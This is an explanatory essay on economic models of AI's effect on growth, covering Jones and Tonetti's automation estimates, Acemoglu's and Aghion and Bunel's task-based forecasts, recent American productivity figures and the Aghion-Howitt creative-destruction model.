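Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws the main evidence for weak links from the history of computers. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix at great speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Despite the increase in computing power, American growth stayed at its usual 2 per cent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises the question of whether someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have expected growth to stay at 2 per cent, or would have expected most workers to become obsolete.

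The standard example of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed. The quality of the other parts could not make up for that failure.

Spending on computers gives a more direct test. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of American business income was about 3.7 per cent before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and 4.3 per cent at its height. The share has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have spent a larger share of their budgets on it as its price fell. With σ below 1, the share would instead fall, as it has since the boom.

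This evidence is about how well cheap computing makes up for a shortage of other things, and much less about how quickly AI will take over tasks that earlier computers could not do. Jones also considers a more pessimistic reading of the same history, in which electricity, engines and semiconductors kept growth from falling below 2 per cent, and AI is the next invention needed to do so.

Jones also applies the argument to single jobs. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training them because software would soon read scans better than they could. Reading scans is one of several complementary tasks in the job, so a machine that does it well makes the others more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car could do all of their work.

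### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of past growth came from automation, then use the estimate to calibrate a forecast. Their model has three kinds of productivity. For each task, ψₖ is how much a unit of capital can do and ψₗ is how much a unit of labour can do. Z multiplies the output of the whole economy and covers everything else, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources. A faster computer raises ψₖ on the tasks computers do. It doesn't raise ψₗ on other tasks, though it can raise the wages of the people who do them.

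As in Zeira's model, each task goes to whichever of the two, machines or people, does it more cheaply. With r as the cost of renting capital and w as the wage, a firm automates a task when

ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w

Suppose that a packing machine costs $30 an hour and fills 60 boxes, while a worker costs $20 and fills 30. The machine costs 50 cents a box and the worker 67 cents, so the firm buys the machine. If technology changes gradually, the firm will have switched at the moment when the two costs were equal, and at that moment the switch saved nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives Jones and Tonetti their main equation, in which s_K is capital's share of income:

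TFP growth = (growth of Z + growth of ψₗ) + s_K · (growth of ψₖ − growth of ψₗ)

They need to know β, the fraction of tasks machines did in each decade, but no statistical agency collects this. They therefore used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list essential tasks that existed in both 1950 and today and that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in one year of each decade. β is the unweighted average of these estimates across tasks.

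In American private business, β, the share of tasks automated, rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Recent figures for individual industries range from about half of tasks in retail to more than 85 per cent in computer manufacturing.

The procedure is still rough. The printed instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results. In the March version, they say they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

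Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, because most estimates for capital and labour as a whole are below 1 and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. Labour in private business became 2.3 per cent more effective each year. Automation at 1.7 per cent a year contributes 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, which leaves −0.1 for Z and people's own improvement combined. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so nearly all of that growth must come from machines. With a capital share of 0.35, machines must have improved 3.6 points a year faster than people. The gap is more than 3 points in every industry that Jones and Tonetti examine.

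These gaps are minimums if firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines. Official statistics have already removed the effect of longer schooling from the near-zero figure for people. Jones and Tonetti also think a graduate today would probably not be much better at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950, except perhaps because of better nutrition.

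They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvement in the machines would have added almost nothing to output. The economy would have lost 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points of annual TFP growth, or 87 per cent using unrounded figures.

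Each cell in the next table gives the minimum gap between machines and people in points a year, followed by the minimum share of TFP growth lost in the freeze. Jones and Tonetti give no lost share for the last column. The freeze starts in 1950 for private business and agriculture and in 1987 for the other industries.

| Sector | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
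| Private business | 2.2; 57% | 3.6; 87% | 6.2; 134% | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 2.3; 22% | 3.2; 28% | 4.9; 39% | 0.7 |
| Computers | 6.9; 14% | 9.5; 20% | 14.1; 30% | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.5; 48% | 5.5; 57% | 7.2; 74% | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 6.5; 37% | 8.5; 50% | 12.1; 73% | 2.2 |
| Software | 1.9; 25% | 3.8; 50% | 7.3; 95% | −1.0 |

A loss above 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen. The result for private business holds across a wide range of σ, but not if the automation rate is halved. The minimum gap then drops to 0.1 points, and Z and people's own improvement could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. The measured rate would be half as high if machines did 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 per cent, which would not be an extreme error.

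The freeze also assumes that machines would have improved at the same pace even if firms could not have put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have changed direction. They also stress that automation's contribution depends on what one counts. Most TFP growth comes from the improvement of machines after the switch, and none comes from the switch itself. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk in Princeton's Markus' Academy lecture series, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, though economic growth is a broader quantity than TFP growth.

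### What infinite productivity would add

Suppose that AI became infinitely productive at some group of tasks. The CES function gives a simple formula for the gain. With the same exponent as before, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each group of tasks, and each group's share of total cost equals its share of that sum. If a group with cost share s becomes infinitely productive, its term falls to zero, because ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and a negative power of infinity is zero. What remains is

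(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) · (old Y)^ρ

Taking both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so for a small group of tasks the percentage gain is about equal to the group's cost share. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which they put at 2 per cent of GDP, and to cognitive work, which they assume is half of all labour income and so a third of GDP.

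| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | +14% | +50% | +238% |

At the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19 per cent (the paper gives 18), about as much as the American economy normally grows in nine years.

However, the formula leaves out a large part of the gain because it holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if the people whose work AI had taken over did nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, output would rise by a further half. The total gain from automating cognitive work would then be 78 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 125 per cent at σ = 0.5. These are upper estimates, since many accountants, for example, would be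 less productive as electricians than the people already doing that work.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same arithmetic to get a hundredfold jump in output. Their result is much larger than Jones and Tonetti's mainly because they assume that AI takes over nine tenths of the economy instead of a third.

The software figure may also be too low. It is based on the publishing industry, which includes software publishers, so it leaves out the programming that banks and carmakers do for themselves.

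### Two simulations of the future

For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Research uses a constant share of output, so automating production also automates research. New ideas raise ψₖ quickly and ψₗ slowly, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback loop a flywheel.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two speeds of machine improvement. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. In both, people get better at any given task by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection" to fit the low numbers in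 their historical results.

Each simulation has three possible endings: machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever, or, in the baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that seem likely to stay with people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

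If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with steady growth. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years but eventually diverge. Full automation makes growth explode, whereas if people keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

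The economy takes a long time to reach the last few tasks. People still do 19 per cent of tasks, and at the historical rate of automation it would take 108 years to bring that down to 3 per cent. The simulation reaches 3 per cent sooner because automation speeds up, but for most of the century it still makes no difference whether machines will ever be able to do those remaining tasks.

The baseline's long-run future depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output rises by 1 per cent, the extra research and automation that it pays for eventually raise output per person by Φ per cent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Otherwise it settles at

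g = Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, Φ is 0.95, and with n at 1 per cent a year long-run growth is 19 per cent. The simulation is slow because the economy takes generations to approach that rate.

Because Φ is so close to 1, small changes in it have large effects in the distant future. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 per cent. In the January version of the paper, Φ was above 1, so the baseline ended in explosive growth. The forecasts for the next few decades changed much less between versions. Income in 2060 was 19 per cent above the steady-growth path in the January version, 13 per cent in the March version and 15 per cent in Jones's May slides.

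If machines everywhere improve like computers, Φ is 2.06 and growth accelerates much sooner. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines take over every task. Jones and Tonetti emphasise how long even this takes. The simulation starts in 2020, so 2060 is about forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve at that pace, and a later start would push the date back.

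The May slides rename this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and show faster growth, at 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040. Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly. He points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. He nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and warns that the harms could arrive before the benefits.

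### Is the past a guide to the pace of automation?

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. He argues that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to carry over to others. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. He expects robots to match typical human workers at general physical labour by around 2030. Weak links would remain, but they would be things like energy supply instead of human labour, so the slow improvement of people would no longer matter.

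The model can show how much faster automation would have to be. When capital's share of income is stable and Z is constant, income per person grows at

0.5% + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that firms automate each year. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 per cent requires an x of about 21 per cent, twelve times the historical rate and five times the rate in computer manufacturing. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers the requirement only to about 15 per cent. For this forecast, then, the pace of automation matters more than the exact value of σ. If firms did automate 21 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would fall from 19 per cent to 2 per cent in eleven years.

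The historical data don't rule this out, but they contain no precedent for it. The Bayesian Investor essay relies on benchmarks, especially measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. Most of its argument depends on that claim. The essay cites research on robot dexterity, but a robot that handles objects well in a laboratory is still a long way from one that can do an electrician's work in a half-renovated house for less money.

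Jones and Tonetti partly answer the critic with their computer simulation, which allows for a break with the past by assuming that all machines will improve as computers have. They treat it as the upper of two extremes and expect reality to fall somewhere between them. The critic objects that this upper extreme is too low, because AI might improve faster than computers have or spread to new tasks more suddenly.

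Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of the January version, which did not yet include the computer simulation. He considers the paper a reasonable account of past automation but sees nothing in the model that is specific to AI. Ideas form a single stock that improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, so the model cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research, or firms that direct their research towards bottlenecks. The second omission is important because, by Jones's own account, weak links earn high returns due to their scarcity, which gives inventors a reason to work on them first.

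Coey also doubts that the parameters would stay the same, because AI might make it easier to find and combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ. In the historical-pattern simulation, raising φ from −2 to −1 and changing nothing else would increase Φ from 0.95 to roughly 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But if growth started at 2 per cent, the explosion would still be more than a century away, according to the earlier formula for the time until a singularity, which Jones and Tonetti use as an approximation with Φ − 1 in place of φ. Better returns to research would therefore change the simulation's long-run outcome but have little effect on its next few decades.

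Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an AI system that does a person's task already counts as capital, so a separate category would change the forecast only if digital workers could do tasks that other machines cannot, or if their numbers grew faster. The disagreement is again about which tasks AI can do and when. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

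### Fixed tasks and hidden gains

Jones and Tonetti assume that the set of tasks never changes, although some of today's tasks, such as repairing computers, did not exist in 1900. They reply that a new technology can be a new way of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, at first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. In the model, each new method raises ψₖ or ψₗ. If tasks are complements, adding new ones directly could have the odd effect of reducing output, because each would be another weak link. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks with them. They say it gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated, and they leave it for future research.

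This answers the objection about new tasks better than the one about how people work with machines. Coey points out that many people use AI to help with a task, whereas in the model either a person or a machine does the whole task. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician faster at the bottleneck tasks, people's productivity could grow by more than 0.5 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti could treat the AI's part as a separate task, but then their assumption about how slowly people improve would apply only to the part people still do.

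In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) argues that slow measured growth can hide large changes in how people live. Coey's example is an economy that produces only houses and computer code, where productivity rises without limit in code but not at all in housing. GDP growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending on each. If σ is below 1, cost disease shrinks code's share of spending towards zero, and GDP growth falls towards zero with it. People may still end up much better off. Coey compares this with electric lighting, whose enormous benefits mostly never appeared in GDP.

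How much better off people end up still depends on σ. Suppose they initially spend half their income on code, and workers move into housing as code becomes free. Their income eventually doubles if σ = 0, quadruples if σ = 0.5, and rises about a thousandfold if σ = 0.9. Growth eventually falls to zero in all three cases, so a low final growth rate is a poor guide to the total gain. But when σ is as low as Jones and Tonetti assume, the total gain is modest too.

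GDP would also record much of this gain before growth faded. Coey accepts that adding up growth over time is a more reasonable guide to living standards than the final rate, but replies that even this works only if people divide their spending in the same way at every level of income and statisticians correctly measure new and better products.

His other point is that σ can change, because inventors have a strong incentive to find substitutes for whatever remains expensive. Baumol's classic example of work that never becomes more productive was the live string quartet, but he later acknowledged that recording and broadcasting had produced close substitutes. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a recording is a new way of doing an old task, so their model can include it without any change in σ. A recording cannot replace the quartet for listeners who want live musicians, and the size of that demand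 will help determine whether machines ever take over the last few per cent of tasks.

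## The case that gains this decade will be small or moderate

Growth over the next ten years hardly depends on whether machines ever take over the last few per cent of tasks. Economists can therefore use a shorter calculation for this period, estimating which tasks AI will make cheaper and by how much, then adding up the savings. Daron Acemoglu did this and estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got about 0.7 points.

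### Hulten's theorem

Both calculations use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Imagine an economy that produces $100 of goods and services a year and spends $5 of that on translating documents. If AI makes translation 20 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce everything it did before and have $1 left over, which is 1 per cent of its output. In general,

TFP gain ≈ s · c

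where s is the task's share of GDP and c is the fraction by which its cost falls.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, does not appear in the theorem. When translation gets cheaper, firms use more of it and less of other things, and σ determines how far they change the mix. But they had already chosen the cheapest mix, so a small change to it saves little more. The theorem therefore holds for any σ as long as the savings are small. It also assumes that prices reflect costs, so it can be inaccurate where a few firms dominate a market.

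### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Acemoglu calculates s and c from four numbers, which Aghion and Bunel list in *AI and Growth* (2024).

The first number is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could make much quicker. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues put it at 19.9 per cent in 2023. The second is the share of exposed tasks in which firms would save money by using AI. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated this at 23 per cent for computer vision, where they had good data on costs. Multiplying the two gives s, about 4.6 per cent of GDP.

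The third number is the saving in labour costs. Acemoglu takes 27 per cent, the average of a 40 per cent gain among professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks and a 14 per cent gain among customer-service agents who used an AI assistant. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so he multiplies by its share, 57 per cent, which gives a c of about 15 per cent. The whole calculation is then

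0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reprints, gives 0.71 per cent as an upper limit.

Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. A password reset either works or fails, so a system can learn from thousands of examples. A doctor treating a persistent cough has to weigh the patient's circumstances and may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on tasks like the doctor's. According to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he put the ten-year gain at about 0.55 per cent in June 2026.

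GDP would rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, which is about as much as the American economy normally grows in half a year.

### What Aghion and Bunel changed

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and the labour share but replace the other three inputs. They also calculate the lowest and highest results that the studies they reviewed would support.

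| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel: lowest | Aghion and Bunel: central | Aghion and Bunel: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of these where AI pays | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

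The gap comes from all three changes, which together multiply Acemoglu's annual gain almost tenfold. The higher exposure alone would raise that gain to 0.21 points, the higher profitability alone to 0.15 and the larger saving alone to 0.10.

The change in profitability is the easiest to defend. The 23 per cent figure reflects what was profitable at the prices of the time, and keeping it for a decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year. In Svanberg's projections, that would make AI worth using in about half of exposed computer-vision tasks within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80 per cent. Aghion and Bunel suspect that generative AI will spread faster than computer vision, but they don't adjust for this.

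Their exposure figure is weaker. It comes from a study based on the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks involved, and it is about three times as high as the two task-based estimates they cite. The study also gives no GDP shares, so Aghion and Bunel assume that exposed tasks are spread fairly evenly across industries. If they had kept Acemoglu's exposure figure and changed only the other two inputs, they would have got 0.23 points a year. But all of these exposure studies date from 2023, so they omit tasks that AI has learned to do since.

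The disagreement over the labour saving is about what an experiment on a single task can show. Aghion and Bunel include a study in which programmers with an AI assistant did a coding task 55.8 per cent faster. Acemoglu leaves it out because he thinks the task was too narrow. His caution is reasonable, because a large gain for one worker can become a much smaller gain in finished products. If writing code takes a third of the work needed to release a program, even instant code would raise the number of releases by at most half, because design, testing and approval would take as long as before.

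The customer-service study is more informative because it followed people in their normal jobs. The agents' productivity rose by 14 per cent in the first month and settled about 25 per cent higher after three months. *What AI means for growth and jobs*, by Aghion and Bunel, uses the later figure. But it also cites a study of other office workers, which found that the weakest performers initially gained the most. If AI mainly brings weaker workers closer to the standard of their best colleagues, these results may be a poor guide to gains in the most skilled work.

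### Comparison with electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect without counting tasks, by assuming that it will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1 per cent from 1921 to 1932, when electricity transformed factories. In the United States, it grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 per cent from 1996 to 2007, during the spread of computers and the internet. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched electricity, or 0.8 points if it matched computers and the internet.

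Electricity took decades to raise productivity. Factories had placed their machines along a central shaft turned by a water wheel or steam engine, and at first their owners used electricity to turn the same shaft. Productivity rose only once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required. Aghion and Bunel estimate the delay at about thirty years. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace hand-written rules in AI, and conclude that large gains could now be close. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put those gains in the 2050s.

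These historical comparisons measure output per hour, while the task calculation measures TFP. With capital's share of income at one third, a TFP gain of 0.68 points a year eventually adds about 1.0 points to annual labour productivity growth, which lies between the two historical figures. This gives the task calculation only limited support, because Aghion and Bunel chose two of the most successful technologies in history and credited them with the whole acceleration. Growth slowed after both waves, to 1.4 per cent in Europe and 1.0 per cent in the United States, and Aghion and Bunel expect it to slow again once firms have finished adopting AI.

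### What the task count leaves out

Both estimates cover AI's use in producing existing goods and services but not in research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI is also an invention that makes inventing easier, as the compound microscope was. Jones attributes about 1 percentage point of annual American growth to new ideas. If AI raised effective research effort by 20 per cent, and the output of ideas rose in proportion, it would at first add 0.2 points to annual growth. That is nearly three times Acemoglu's estimate but less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's.

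Aghion told Partridge, in *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, that the 0.68 figure "probably slightly underestimates" the effect of AI because it omits new ideas. "Slightly" is his judgement, since he and Bunel did not calculate how much new ideas would add. They point out that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to test them. They also describe the boost to growth from research as permanent, although in a semi-endogenous model a one-off improvement in research tools would raise growth only temporarily. Aghion adds that the gain could be much smaller than 0.68 points if weak competition let dominant firms stifle innovation.

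*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four ways in which AI can raise productivity in Acemoglu's model. His estimate covers two of them, automating more tasks and helping workers with the tasks they keep. It leaves out the creation of new tasks and further improvement at tasks that machines already do. Omitting further improvement could be serious, because Jones and Tonetti find that most past gains from automation came from machines that kept improving after firms had adopted them.

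Acemoglu thinks new tasks could matter a great deal. He told Cowen (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, that 40 to 50 per cent of the work people now do in the United States is related to tasks that are new since the Second World War. But he doesn't know what new tasks generative AI will bring, and he doubts that companies are trying hard enough to create them. His estimate therefore applies if firms mostly use AI to do existing work more cheaply.

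Finally, Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, which means that it becomes less accurate as the savings grow. If all tasks have the same σ, the exact factor by which TFP rises is

[s · (1 − c)^(1−σ) + 1 − s]^(−1/(1−σ))

In Aghion and Bunel's central case, AI cuts costs by 23 per cent in tasks that make up 30 per cent of GDP. The theorem gives a gain of 6.8 per cent, while the exact formula gives 7.7 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 8.9 per cent at σ = 2. The theorem's error is small compared with the uncertainty about the inputs. It becomes very large only if AI makes a big part of the economy almost free. For example, if all cognitive work became free, the theorem would give a gain of 33 per cent, while the exact formula would give 125 per cent at σ = 0.5.

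Acemoglu's defence is that nothing of that size will happen soon. Automation raises productivity only if the machine is much cheaper or better than the person, because the cost of fitting it into a business can cancel out a small advantage. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence. In his view, present systems are a long way from that because they miss social cues, fail to connect ideas from different fields and are unreliable in complicated professional work. His estimate therefore depends on a forecast about technology, and someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 can accept his formula but reject his result.

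### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019.

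AI can't explain most of that 0.7-point increase, although the increase is close to what Aghion and Bunel expect from AI. Nearly three of those years had passed before ChatGPT appeared, and growth over the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. Growth in the earlier period was also unusually slow. Quartz (2026) noted in June 2026 that the official average since 2019, then 2.1 per cent, matched the average since 1947.

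Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide because the figures vary widely and are later revised. At annual rates, productivity grew by 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, by 0.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and by 3.6 per cent in the third. The September release of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4 per cent, and a revision two months later raised it to 2.1 per cent. Output has grown faster than hours worked, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, sees signs of a lasting change in this. It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with other efficiency gains and a better allocation of workers.

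Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. One would expect such a fall if firms were automating work, even if productivity gains were small, because replacing a worker with a slightly cheaper machine still moves income from labour to capital. Acemoglu told Cowen that studies of firms and industries clearly show automation lowering labour's share, but he warned that the national figure is harder to interpret because it also changes when some kinds of company grow relative to others.

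Evidence that firms use AI also does not show that they profit from it. In a 2023 French survey cited by Aghion and Bunel, 72 per cent of employers using AI said it had improved their staff's performance, mostly by reducing tedious work. The survey covered only employers that had already adopted AI, and it recorded their opinions rather than measuring their output. Aghion and Bunel's central case requires much more: profitable use in tasks worth 30 per cent of GDP within ten years. Baily and colleagues, who are more hopeful about AI's eventual effect, warn that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

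### Figures that would refute the estimates

To test the estimates against official data, we need to assume how fast productivity would have grown without AI. The next table uses two growth rates for this, the 1.5 per cent recorded from 2007 to 2019 and the long-run average of 2.1 per cent. It converts TFP into labour productivity with a capital share of one third, assuming that investment has had time to catch up.

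| Estimate | Points added to labour productivity growth | Average growth if 1.5% without AI | Average growth if 2.1% without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel, digital wave | 0.8 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central task count | 1.0 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, electricity wave | 1.3 | 2.8% | 3.4% |

Ten years of productivity growth at 3 per cent would be very hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate, unless something other than AI caused the acceleration. Growth of 2.2 per cent would fit his estimate but would be weak evidence for it, because the effect he predicts is too small to detect in these data. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. That revision was about twice the effect Acemoglu predicts.

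Data on tasks could refute his estimate sooner. If firms used AI profitably in tasks worth 20 per cent of GDP, with the savings he assumes, the gain would be 0.31 percentage points a year, more than four times his estimate. Savings well above 27 per cent on work that is hard to learn would also count against it.

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate would be too high if productivity growth stayed near 2.1 per cent throughout the decade, unless growth without AI would have fallen to about 1.1 per cent. It would also be too high if AI remained worth using in only 23 per cent of exposed tasks, because the gain would then be 0.31 points a year even with their other inputs unchanged. The estimate covers the decade from 2024. If AI added nothing to TFP in the first three years, reaching the expected 6.8 per cent gain would require an extra 1.0 points of TFP growth a year over the remaining seven.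 That is equivalent to about 1.5 points of labour productivity growth a year, more than either electricity or computers added.

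## The case that growth depends on what innovators can earn before they are displaced

The models so far mostly do not explain how much research people do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a constant share of output goes to research, and the task calculations leave research out. In a creative-destruction model, people do research only if they expect it to pay better than other work. AI could help a firm take over a market and then help another firm displace it.

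Joseph Schumpeter expected creative destruction to end free-market economies. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2025) contrasts this with Aghion and Howitt's 1992 result that growth through creative destruction can continue indefinitely.

### The Aghion-Howitt model

Suppose the economy has a single product and one firm, the incumbent, makes the best version of it. People either work for the incumbent or do research. Let n be the share in research and x = 1 − n the share in production. Each researcher makes h innovations a year on average, so one arrives in the economy every 1/(hn) years on average. Each innovator takes over the market with a product q times as good as the incumbent's.

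An innovation is worth what an investor would pay for the incumbent's position. Call this v. If investors can earn an interest rate r elsewhere, the position must return r·v a year. It brings in a profit π, but the owner also risks losing the whole value at a rate of hn a year. This gives r·v = π − hn·v, or

v = π / (r + hn)

With r at 5 per cent, a firm that earns $15 million a year is worth $300 million if nobody can displace it. It is worth $100 million at a displacement rate of 10 per cent a year and $50 million at 25 per cent. A patent doesn't remove this risk. In the Nobel Prize committee's version of the model, patents last for ever, but a displaced firm's patent is worthless because it covers a product that nobody wants any more.

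People choose between research and production by comparing the pay. A production worker earns the wage w, and a researcher expects h innovations a year, each worth q·v because a better product earns proportionally more. People move between the two until

w = h · q · v

Adding researchers makes research less attractive, because each innovation earns a profit for a shorter time and because fewer people are left in production, which raises wages there.

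Each innovation adds ln q to the logarithm of output, or about 18 per cent when q = 1.2, so average growth is

g = hn · ln q

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion infers that growth is higher where firms displace one another more often and where each innovation is larger.

Solving the model takes a production function. Let output be y = A·√x, where A is the quality of the product, and assume that a displaced firm leaves the market at once. Customers pay the incumbent what its product adds to their own output, which makes its revenue half of y. It hires workers until another one would add no more to revenue than the wage, so half of the revenue goes on wages and half is profit. Measured relative to A, profit is √x/4 and the wage is 1/(4√x). The pay condition then becomes

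r + hn = hq · (1 − n)

With r = 5 per cent, q = 1.2 and h = 0.5, half of all people do research. An incumbent lasts four years on average, and the economy grows by 4.6 per cent a year. These figures are only illustrative.

Now suppose that AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, so that h rises to 5. Incumbents last less than five months, and the value of an innovation falls by 90 per cent. Yet the share of people in research rises slightly, to 54 per cent, and growth becomes almost eleven times as fast. Each innovation earns much less, but each researcher makes ten times as many. (This assumes φ = 1. With φ below 1, growth would fall back over time.)

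Faster displacement therefore need not discourage research. It could do so if AI makes incumbents easier to displace without raising researchers' output to match.

### Too little research or too much

Even without AI, the market may not produce the best amount of research. In the example, a 20 per cent better product raises output by 20 per cent permanently, but its inventor earns a profit for only about four years. This pushes research below the best amount.

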